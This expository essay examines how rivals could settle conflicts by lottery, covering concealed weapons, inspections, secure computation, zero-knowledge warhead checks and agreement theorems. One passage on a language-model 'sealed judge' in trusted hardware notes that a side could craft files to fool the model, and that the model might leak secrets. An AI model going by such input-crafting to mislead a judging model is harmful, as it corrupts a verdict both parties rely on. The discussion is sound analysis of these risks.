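While the weapon is secret, no odds suit both sides, and a war is worth 0.7 to A. If A reveals the weapon, both sides would accept a lottery that gives A a chance between 0.5 and 0.7, but A could already get the equivalent of 0.7 by fighting. At the midpoint, 0.6, A would be 0.1 worse off than if it had kept the secret and fought. A therefore keeps the secret and attacks, and B gets a war worth 0.1 instead of the 0.4 chance of the prize it could have had at the midpoint.

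Disclosure can benefit A only if it lowers A's chance of winning a war by less than the two sides' combined costs of war. If the rivals would set the lottery's odds to match the odds of the war, the drop must be smaller than A's own cost of war. A weapon that still gave A a 0.75 chance of winning the war after B had prepared for it would be worth showing, because A would get a 0.75 chance in the lottery instead of a war worth 0.7.

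A and B could both do better if B learned about the weapon but could not prepare for it. B would then accept a lottery that gave A up to a 0.9 chance of winning, and a lottery at 0.8 would give each side 0.1 more than the surprise war. But B has strong reason to prepare once it knows, and a promise not to would be hard to enforce.

B's suspicion can partly replace disclosure. If B thinks there is at least a one in three chance that A has such a weapon, and that A would have an even chance of winning without it, B will concede A odds of 0.7 without proof. But a suspicious B may start to prepare, which gives A a reason to seem harmless.

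### Feigning weakness

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models that problem. A knows whether it is strong or weak, and makes a single demand. B either accepts the demand, or rejects it and then decides whether to buy extra arms before the war begins. The extra arms are worth buying only if A is strong, so a strong A wants B to think it strong while they bargain and weak if they fight.

The model divides a prize, but we can also read its demands as lottery odds. Suppose a weak A wins with probability 0.2 if B has not armed and 0.15 if it has, while a strong A wins with probability 0.9 if B has not armed and 0.7 if it has. War costs each side 0.05 of the prize's value, and arming costs B another 0.1. B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and will arm only if it puts the chance that A is strong above one third.

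In one equilibrium with these numbers, a weak A always demands odds of about 0.48. A strong A demands the same odds half the time and 0.85 the other half. Only a strong A would demand 0.85, so B refuses that demand 92% of the time and arms for the war that follows. B refuses the lower demand half the time, but then fights without arming. A strong A expects about 0.67 from either demand, because the lower one gives it worse odds if B accepts but a better outcome in war if B refuses.

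When B refuses the modest demand of a strong A, A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at about 0.57. A has deliberately created this optimism gap of about 0.47. Because A encouraged B's confidence, A can't treat it as evidence that B is strong. Mutual optimism can therefore persist even when a strong side could end it.

Feints don't become more common when surprise brings a greater reward. If arming cut a strong A's chance of winning to 0.6 rather than 0.7, B would arm on a weaker suspicion that A was strong, and a strong A would feign weakness only a quarter of the time.

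Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to send United Nations forces into North Korea. China warned them but did not visibly prepare for a large war, and the Americans concluded it would probably stay out. In late November their commanders estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. In fact China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them at night and hiding them by day. Officers could shoot any soldier who moved while aircraft were overhead. The Chinese counter-attack then broke an offensive that General MacArthur had expected to end the war by Christmas.

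An open deployment might have deterred the Americans, but it would also have exposed the Chinese army to their air force. Slantchev accepts that war may have been unavoidable by November, in which case China gave up little by hiding its strength. The episode fits the model but does not show that the fear of countermeasures caused the war.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study rivals who start with no private information and invest in their armies before they bargain. They show, for a large class of models, that each rival has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

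Arming in secret can defeat itself if the rival expects it. Suppose A can buy weapons that raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, at a price of 0.05 of the prize, and B cannot see the purchase. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If B were sure that A had bought the weapons, it would concede odds of 0.7, so A could save its money and get the same odds. If B were sure that A had not bought them, it would offer only 0.5. A could then buy them and fight, which is worth 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55, more than B's offer. B therefore cannot be sure either way, and A has to be unpredictable. If A could show B the weapons without helping B counter them, though, it would do so and get odds of 0.7. The risk of countermeasures helps explain why a government might pay to keep such a purchase secret.

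In a study of spying and diplomacy, Lindsey (2016) similarly concludes that, under broad conditions, states will often fail both to disclose information about themselves and to gather it about their opponents. Uncertainty can therefore still cause war even when states have better ways of gathering information.

### Which weapons governments reveal

Governments show off some weapons and hide others. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that the choice depends on how easily the rival could counter the weapon and whether its owner has anything to replace it. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a way of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw.

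In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines very well, but kept this secret because the Soviets might make the submarines quieter if they knew. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway. The Americans lost some of their advantage, much as A does when B learns about A's weapon. It took them years to recover part of what they had lost.

Green and Long's other cases include both concealment and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply, so the Americans kept it secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it.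 The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive and bureaucratically difficult to change their procedures.

A government may also show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. If A could do the same with its secret weapon, B would accept 0.8 as A's chance of winning without knowing how to reduce it, and both sides would accept odds from 0.7 to 0.9. Simply telling B about the weapon would probably not work, since any government could claim to have one. Cryptography offers another way to show a result while keeping the secret behind it hidden.

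Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, apply the argument to long peacetime rivalries. Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War. They find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can respond. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, summarises the contrast they draw between these rivalries and crises or wars, when secrecy is especially valuable. This creates a difficulty for a settlement lottery, because rivals would most need to know each other's strength when both have the most reason to hide it.

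Holmes adds a practical objection to extreme secrecy. Forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may get poor results from it in battle. A's estimate of 0.8 may then be too high, and A would be fighting to protect an advantage it doesn't have.

### Inspections that expose too much

The same problem affects arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both sides would save money, because inspections reveal more than cheating. They can also show where bases are weak, for example, which the inspecting side could use in a war. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but enough inspectors could make cheating almost certain to fail.

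This can prevent a deal. Suppose two evenly matched rivals, A and B, agree to limit their armies and split a disputed territory equally. War costs each 0.1 of the territory's value. Each base that A inspects raises A's chance of winning a war by 0.02. After six inspections that chance is 0.62 and war is worth 0.52 to A, so A would rather attack than keep its half. If B will cheat unless A inspects at least eight bases, no number of inspections can keep B from cheating without leading A to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, however tempting it is to cheat.

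They find this conflict between transparency and security in three settings. The first is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

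American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. In 1950 they had taken China's lack of visible preparations as evidence that it would not fight. Both inferences resemble unravelling, since they treat not showing something as a sign that there is nothing good to show. Both were wrong because Iraq and China each had another reason for secrecy.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France might have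 stopped trusting Britain's promise of help against Germany if it had known how low the stocks were.

In Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. The two governments later settled on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Their 1987 treaty banned all land-based intermediate-range missiles.

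Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure indicates how much was at stake, but the problem with inspections didn't cause all of that spending, since other disputes also kept the rivals arming. The documents from each case are stronger evidence because they record governments weighing what inspectors would see.

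Inspections to set the odds of a lottery would have to reveal even more than arms treaty inspections do. A treaty inspector can count one kind of missile and ignore the rest of the arsenal, but an estimate of who would win a war depends on everything that could affect the outcome.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Chip records could show whether a laboratory had exceeded a threshold, but they could also reveal how often it runs experiments or how fast its government could mobilise computing power. The software that detects a forbidden run can also be used to infer these other facts, and stored records may reveal more later. A better monitor could therefore make agreement harder, because the monitored side would release less data. Daley treats this as a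 risk to design against, and notes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring can show compliance without exposing the other information when a state is trying to extract secrets.

### Whether more information favours peace

In the secret weapon example, giving B more information would prevent the war, but A is unwilling to supply it. Information can also cause a war. In the two-type example, before either side knows its own type, each puts its chance of winning at 0.5, values war at 0.4, and accepts a fair coin toss. Each then inspects its own army and keeps the result secret. If either side can attack alone and the coin toss is still the only settlement on offer, strong sides now refuse it and three in four pairings end in war, so the rivals would have done better to toss the coin before inspecting their armies.

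Private knowledge of what the prize is worth can have the opposite effect. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which each side decides how far to escalate before backing down. Further escalation raises the risk of a disaster that neither side controls. The side that backs down first gets 1, and its rival gets 1 plus the value it places on prevailing. If disaster comes first, both get nothing. The model concerns stakes rather than strength, and each side learns only about its own stakes.

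Suppose prevailing is worth between 0 and 10 to each side, with every value equally likely. Neither side knows its own figure, so both act on the average, 5. By waiting a moment longer, a side may gain 5 if its rival backs down, or lose 1 if disaster strikes. The expected gain and loss balance when disaster is five times as likely in that moment as the rival backing down. Since either side may back down, the chance that one does so before disaster is 2/(2 + 5), or 0.286.

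If each side instead knows exactly what winning is worth to it, the chance of peace rises to 0.533. A side backs down sooner if it learns it has little to gain and holds out longer if it learns it has a lot to gain. The earlier concessions have the larger effect because only one side has to concede to end the crisis. Sorokin and Winter prove that peace becomes more likely whenever the two sides are alike beforehand, their stakes are independent, and both learn more about their own stakes without expecting higher stakes on average. Both sides' expected payoffs also rise. Higher stakes, by contrast, make peace less likely.

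When only one of two similar sides learns slightly more, peace still becomes more likely, but the initial effect is half as large. Between sides that already differ, learning more can make peace less likely. For example, if stakes range from 0 to 1, one side may know its own stakes exactly while the other knows almost nothing about its own and acts as if they were about one half. The ignorant side backs down almost at once against most opponents, so the chance of peace is above 0.9999. If it also knew its stakes exactly, the chance would be 0.873. Sorokin and Winter prove that the chance of peace between unequal sides like these can fall even when only one side learns slightly more.

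Their game has no offers and no lottery, so these figures don't apply to a lottery that settles a dispute. In such a lottery, a side's stakes affect only how large its war costs are relative to the prize. Rivals who agree on the chance of victory can therefore still set the lottery's odds to match each side's chance of winning the war, whatever each learns about its stakes.

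## Computing the odds without exposing the secrets

The lottery's odds have to depend on both sides' secrets, but the rivals don't have to show them to each other. Suppose A's strength is a number *a*, B's is a number *b*, and both agree that A would win a war with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A trusted inspector could visit both armies, work out this fraction and announce it as the odds, without either side inspecting the other's army.

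The inspector would then know both sides' secrets, and both sides would have to trust the inspector to report honestly and keep quiet afterwards. Rivals on the brink of war may not know anyone they both trust that much.

### What the odds give away

Announcing the odds reveals some secret information, even if the inspector discloses nothing else. If A knows that *a* is 3 and hears odds of 0.6, it can solve 3/(3 + *b*) = 0.6 and learn that *b* is 2.

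War costs allow the inspector to give somewhat less precise odds. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, both will accept odds within 0.1 of the war's own odds. The inspector can then round to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and neither side will do worse than by fighting. If A has a strength of 3 and hears 0.5, it learns only that *b* is between 2 and 4.5. If war costs each side just 0.02 of a very valuable prize, the steps can be no wider than 0.04, and the odds reveal much more.

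It is usually better to keep the odds secret and announce only the winner. Suppose A's strength is 3 and A thinks *b* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so its chance of losing is either 0.25 or 0.5. If A loses, it puts the probability that *b* is 3 at 0.5/(0.25 + 0.5), or two thirds. If A wins, it puts that probability at 0.4. Both sides have to commit to the formula before they know what odds it will produce. They can do so safely if the formula matches the odds in a war, because each then saves its war costs whatever the other's strength is.

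These small leaks add up if the same rivals settle several disputes this way. A second loss would raise A's probability that *b* is 3 to 80%, and a fifth would raise it to 97%. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) examines a similar leak in a proposed method for inspecting warheads. Each measurement gives a single number, the fraction of an X-ray beam that gets through a hidden object, which reveals almost nothing about the object's shape. But from 1,030 simulated measurements with 1% noise, the researchers could reconstruct the layers inside spheres modelled on a simplified warhead. They assumed that the object was symmetrical and its centre was known, and they left out a foil that disguises the readings in the full method. Even so, rivals would be wise to limit how many questions they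 answer as well as how much each answer reveals.

### Doing without the inspector

Two rivals can carry out the inspector's calculation between themselves. In 1982 Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Suppose Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both between 1 and 10. One of Yao's solutions works as follows:

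1. Alice publishes a key with which anyone can encrypt a number but only she can decrypt it. Bob encrypts a large random number *x*, subtracts *j* − 1 from the result and sends her the answer.
2. Alice counts up from Bob's number to get ten consecutive numbers, and decrypts them all. The *j*-th gives *x* and the others give gibberish, but she can't tell which is which.
3. Alice divides each decrypted number by a prime and keeps the remainder. She leaves the first *i* remainders alone, adds 1 to all the later ones, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
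4. Bob looks at the *j*-th number. If it equals the remainder of *x*, Alice has at least as much money as he does. If it is 1 too high, he is richer. He tells her which.

If Alice has 5 million and Bob has 7 million, he finds that she added 1 to the seventh number, so he knows she has less than 7 million. He learns nothing from the other numbers because he doesn't know their original values.

Yao proved that two people can compute any function of two private numbers under the same protection, so that neither learns more than they could infer from the result and their own number. The amount of data they exchange grows with the number of elementary logical steps in the calculation. In one of his applications, the buyer and seller of a house each enter a complete negotiating strategy and learn only the price, or that there is no deal. He extended the results to random outcomes, such as dealing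 cards over the telephone, so A and B could also draw the winner of their lottery as part of the same computation.

This method, called secure two-party computation, relies on mathematics instead of a trusted inspector. Bob might still lie to Alice in the last step, but Yao showed how to make it very likely that she would catch him. Yao noted that no protocol can prevent Alice from behaving as if she had a different fortune. Similarly, a weak side can enter a high number for its strength, just as it could lie to the clerk, and the computation would produce even odds based on the lies.

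### Proving that the input is true

A side might instead prove that its number is right while keeping the details hidden. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob checks that the totals match. If she had rigged one pair, there would be only a one in ten chance that he left it uncounted. He learns almost nothing about how many marbles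 the bags held, because he doesn't know how many were already in the last two buckets.

Glaser and his co-authors wanted to do the same with nuclear warheads. A state that dismantles warheads under a treaty has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing their design. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes inside a box. They fired neutrons through the box at seven detectors, where each neutron that registers forms a bubble. Before the test, the object's owner privately loads each detector with just enough bubbles to bring its total to about 1,200 if the object matches a reference item. A genuine object therefore gives the same reading in every detector, as if nothing had been in the beam, and the inspector learns nothing about what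 is in the box.

A cheating owner could load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which loaded set to use on the reference item and which on the object under test. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. In the experiment, the genuine arrangement of cubes gave readings that varied only by chance. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave readings that chance alone would produce about 1.3% of the time. A fake also leaves a pattern in the detectors that reveals something about the objects, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

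The method needs at least one reference warhead that the inspectors know is real, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The owner may fear that it records too much, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has tampered with it. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for anyone to check, so for *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a neutron counter from about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to X-ray or test. It displays only the number of neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows, and the sensitive signal passes through just 15 of the components. The device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. But someone could still swap a component at the factory or in transit, and Kowitt and colleagues leave open how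 the two sides would certify the supply of parts, the detector and the neutron source.

An army is far harder to certify than a warhead. Inspectors can check a warhead by comparing it with a reference item, but no instrument can measure morale, training or the quality of a plan. Each side's incentive to look strong makes the task easier. A side that leaves weapons out of its declaration only lowers its own odds, so inspectors would mainly have to catch fakes, such as dummy tanks.

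Cryptography could then connect the inspections to the lottery. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for tracking warheads that uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes whose contents the sender can't change later. A state uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that its sealed records comply with a treaty, without opening them. A side could similarly seal a list of its forces, let inspectors check a few entries, and prove that the strength it enters into the computation follows from the list. The proof would guarantee only that the number matches the list, so the sides would still depend on the inspectors to establish that the list matches the army.

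### A sealed judge

Secure computation also needs an exact formula, whereas an estimate of who would win a war draws on plans, intelligence reports and maps. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such tasks to a machine-learning model that both sides trust. The two sides agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs, and the model must retain nothing afterwards. In a settlement lottery, each side would submit its secret files and the model would estimate the odds. A random draw inside the sealed system would then pick the winner, and the only output would be "A" or "B".

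*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes the first working version of this kind of system. The system runs a language model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's other software can't read or alter. The environment also produces a signed certificate of the program it is running, so each side can check that it is the agreed one. With cryptography alone, a protected language model can take hundreds of seconds to produce each word or part of a word. The hardware is much faster, but it does not stop the model from repeating secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained the model not to do this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. A judge that can output only one of two letters can leak little this way.

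Both sides must trust the manufacturer of the hardware, which may be difficult if it is based in one of the rival countries. Duddu and He also do not address side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from clues such as a computer's timing or power use. Both sides must also trust the model's judgement. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can prove that a model will answer an imprecise question correctly. They also point out that both sides can fully check an open model, whose internal numbers are public, but each side can also test files on it in private until it finds some that fool the model.

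| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What leaks | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Access to both armies | The odds, or only the winner | Everything, to the inspector | The inspector |
| Secure two-party computation | One number from each side | The winner | What the result implies | The mathematics, and each other's numbers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An object or a sealed record | Pass or fail | Nothing else, if the owner is honest | The equipment and the reference item, or the record |
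| Sealed judge | Secret files | The winner | What the result implies, and anything that escapes the hardware | The manufacturer, the model and the files |

### Disclosure to a committed rival

Sometimes a side can prove its strength only by giving its rival a way to reduce it. In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a country can let inspectors assess its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that its rival could attack. A strong country would rather risk war than admit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that a side should reveal its private information only to a rival that has already committed to use it for the agreed bargain. In the solution given in a 2022 version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the strong country admits the inspectors only if its rival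 has committed to offer terms that match the country's strength and to leave the weak point alone.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any bargain can be an equilibrium under the following conditions:

- The players have a common prior about each other's types.
- Each can prove its type, and none can prove a false one.
- Each hands its decisions to a commitment device, which can read the other devices before it discloses anything or acts.
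- All of them can see the same random signal, such as a public draw.
- The bargain is feasible, meaning that some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, would bring it about.
- Every type expects at least as much from the bargain as it could secure if the others kept their secrets from it and did their worst.

With two players, each player's device checks whether the other player's device is the agreed one. If so, it discloses its owner's type and carries out the bargain. Otherwise it keeps the type secret and punishes the other player. Nobody gains by switching to another device, because a player who switches is punished and learns nothing. The earlier result that every type must get the same expected chance in the lottery no longer applies, because it assumed that nobody could check the players' claims.

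This solves the problem of A's secret weapon, which gives A an 80% chance of winning by surprise but only 60% if B has time to prepare. Suppose B commits not to prepare and to give A odds of 0.8 if A proves it has the weapon and 0.5 if it does not. Disclosure then no longer weakens A, so both sides would accept odds from 0.7 to 0.9. B must commit before A discloses the weapon, because otherwise B could prepare and fight a war worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 the lottery offers it.

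If A wants to keep the weapon secret for future disputes, it can show the proof to a sealed judge instead of to B. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has the weapon. If B learns only that it has lost the draw, its estimate rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or about 15%.

The devices in the theorem recognise only an exact counterpart, so two slightly different devices would fight even if both would accept the same bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a computer program that simulates the other side's program and cooperates if that program would disclose and keep to the bargain. Two such programs could simulate each other for ever, so each one discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a shared random signal makes them do so together. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is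 0.01 and the largest payoff is the whole prize, that is about 2% of the prize.

Letting a rival read the program may expose the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything a device had refused to disclose. The rivals would also need to know that the copies were genuine. In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet had the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

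Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply a similar idea to inventors, who have to describe an invention to sell it but may then lose it to a buyer who doesn't pay. AI agents for the two sides negotiate inside trusted hardware. If they agree, it releases the invention and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes everything. But the hardware can protect only secrets up to a certain value. Suppose *k* providers would have to collude to steal a secret, each breach has a probability *p* of detection, and a provider would pay a penalty *C* if caught. Stephenson and colleagues put the limit at

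*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With three providers and an even chance of detecting each breach, the hardware can protect secrets worth up to 21 times the penalty. No government can fine a company more than the company owns, so a secret that could decide a war may be worth more than 21 times the largest possible penalty.

### Asking for secrecy, and agreeing on the formula

Asking for one of these procedures can also reveal information. Suppose again that B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has a secret weapon. If A would always ask for a sealed judge when it has the weapon, but only one time in ten when it does not, a request raises B's estimate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 53%. B may then start preparing before it has committed to anything. The rivals could avoid this by agreeing, before either has anything to hide, to use the procedure for every dispute.

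All these methods also require the two sides to agree on how their secrets determine the odds. This is easy in the two-type example, but much harder for the rivals who disagree about the untried guns. Even if they gave a sealed judge every document they own, each would want a judge that shared its view of the firepower theory, so agreeing on a judge would be no easier than agreeing on the odds.

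## Agreement theorems and how fast talk brings probabilities together

Rivals who share a prior may be able to agree on the odds by telling each other their estimates, without pooling their secrets or entering them into a sealed computation. This idea builds on Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

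### A proof with four situations

Suppose A and B think four situations are equally likely. A would win a war in situations 1 and 4, and B would win in situations 2 and 3. A can tell situations 1 and 2 from situations 3 and 4, but cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. B can tell only whether the situation is 4. The example is Aumann's, except for the war.

| Situation | Who would win | What A thinks possible | A's estimate of its chance | What B thinks possible | B's estimate of A's chance |
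|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | B | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B | 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | A | 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

If the true situation is 1, A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2 and B puts A's chance at 1/3. A knows B's estimate because B would say 1/3 in both situation 1 and situation 2, and B knows A's estimate because A would say 1/2 in any situation. But B's estimate is not common knowledge. B thinks the situation might be 3, and in situation 3 A would think it might be 4, where B would be certain that A would win. So B cannot be sure that A knows B's estimate.

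A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that such a chain of doubts can reach, which here means all four. Suppose both estimates were common knowledge. A's estimate would then be the same in all four situations. These divide exactly into groups of situations that A cannot tell apart, and if A's chance of winning is the same within each group, it is also the same across all four situations together. The four situations also divide exactly into B's groups, so B's estimate must equal that overall chance too, which makes the two estimates equal.

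In the table, A's overall chance is 1/2. B could not say 1/3 in all four situations, because its estimates have to average 1/2. It says 1/3 in three situations and 1 in the fourth.

The theorem has three main premises:

- A and B have a common prior, so they give the situations the same weights.
- Both update by Bayes' rule. Each rules out only situations that are false and keeps the relative weights of the rest.
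- Their posteriors are common knowledge.

Each side must also know what the other would learn in each situation. Aumann argues that this adds no further assumption, because a full description of a situation includes what each side learns in it. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) weaken the first premise by requiring only that two people hold the same probabilities given the information they have in common. The rivals who disagree about the untried guns do not meet even this weaker condition, because they have all their information in common.

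### Taking turns to announce estimates

Announcing an estimate can change the other side's estimate, so one exchange may not be enough. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior who keep taking turns will eventually agree, provided that the number of possible situations is finite. In situation 1, the conversation goes as follows:

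1. A says 1/2. It would say this in any situation, so B learns nothing.
2. B says 1/3. In situation 4 it would have said 1, so A now knows that the situation isn't 4.
3. A says 1/2 again. In situation 3 it would now be sure of losing and would have said 0, so B can rule out situation 3.
4. B says 1/2, and neither has any reason to change again.

If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.05, no odds would have suited both sides at the start, because A needed at least a 0.45 chance of winning the lottery and B would have conceded at most 0.38. After the conversation, both would accept any chance for A from 0.45 to 0.55.

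A changed B's mind by repeating the same estimate. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed conversations in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of turns and then suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), showed that almost any finite series of estimates could come from two rational people with a common prior. The only exception is a series in which one person is certain and the other doesn't agree at once. In one of the paper's examples, the first speaker keeps saying 3/4 and the second keeps saying 1/4, until the second switches to 3/4. In another, both say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4.

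A mediator who hears two generals repeat themselves therefore can't conclude that they have different priors. Matching estimates also don't show that the generals have nothing left to learn. In the last example, rivals who agreed to a lottery at odds of 1/4 would have stopped talking before discovering that their combined information favoured A three to one.

A listener also can't tell from an estimate how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people tossing a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen one head puts the chance of another at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If each person has seen one toss and both know this, they both move to 1/2 as soon as they exchange estimates of 2/3 and 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may give more weight to their own, and they have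 to keep talking. Two general staffs would have the same difficulty if each judged its chances from skirmishes the other had not seen.

### Why these rivals would not bet on the war

The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982, is closely related to Aumann's result. Suppose traders share a prior, do not like risk for its own sake, and have nothing to gain from trading before they receive private news. The theorem implies that the news alone cannot make it common knowledge that they would all gain from a trade.

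The four situations show why. Suppose B could sell A a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if A wins the war. In situation 1, A thinks the ticket is worth 1/2 and B thinks it is worth 1/3, so both seem to gain from the sale. But B would never sell in situation 4, so if A knew that the situation was 3 or 4, an offer from B would mean that it was 3 and the ticket was worthless. A therefore buys only in situations 1 and 2. B can infer that the ticket is worth 1/2 if A wants to buy it, so B should not sell it for 0.4.

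Unlike a trade of this kind, a settlement lottery saves the costs of war, so both sides can gain from it and know that the other gains too.

We must assume better reasoning from people to rule out bets between them than to rule out disagreement. Geanakoplos (1989) showed that people who make certain errors in processing information still cannot agree to disagree, but may bet against each other.

### How long the conversation lasts

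*The Complexity of Agreement* proves that if two rational rivals with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. Aaronson had expected to find that rivals might need too many rounds ever to finish.

The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate across the situations. Each time the listener takes in an estimate and replies, this average rises by the average squared difference between the two estimates. In the four-situation example, it is 0.25 for A's first estimate, 0.333 for B's reply and 0.375 for A's second estimate, and then it stops rising. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². Since no estimate is above 1, the average square can't exceed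 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The argument works because the replies to a given estimate must average that estimate. A says 1/2 in all four situations, and B's replies of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1 average 1/2. An observer who has heard only the announcements should therefore expect B's reply to average A's estimate. Aaronson says that the speakers should expect this too, which is too strong, since in situation 1 A knows that B will say 1/3. The observer can use the average to check the premises. If A's generals said 0.7 in many disputes and B's replies put A's chance at 0.5 on average, the two sides could not both be honest Bayesians with a common prior.

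Rivals choosing lottery odds only need their estimates of A's chance of winning to be within cA + cB of each other, so ε can be as large as the total cost of the war.

| War cost to each side | ε | 1/ε² | Limit on messages if δ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 625 | 6,250 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 250,000 | 2,500,000 |

When the prize is very valuable compared with the damage of war, the rivals may therefore have to talk for much longer. The table's limits apply when each message gives an exact number, which could take many digits. Aaronson shows that two-bit messages also work, with each side saying only whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary observer who hears every message but has no private information. The number of messages is still of order 1/ε² for a fixed δ, which for total costs of 0.2 means about 25 bits if we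 ignore constants. But the constants are large. The proof guarantees agreement only after 3,072/(δε²) messages, or 768,000 in the table's first row, although Aaronson did not try to reduce this figure.

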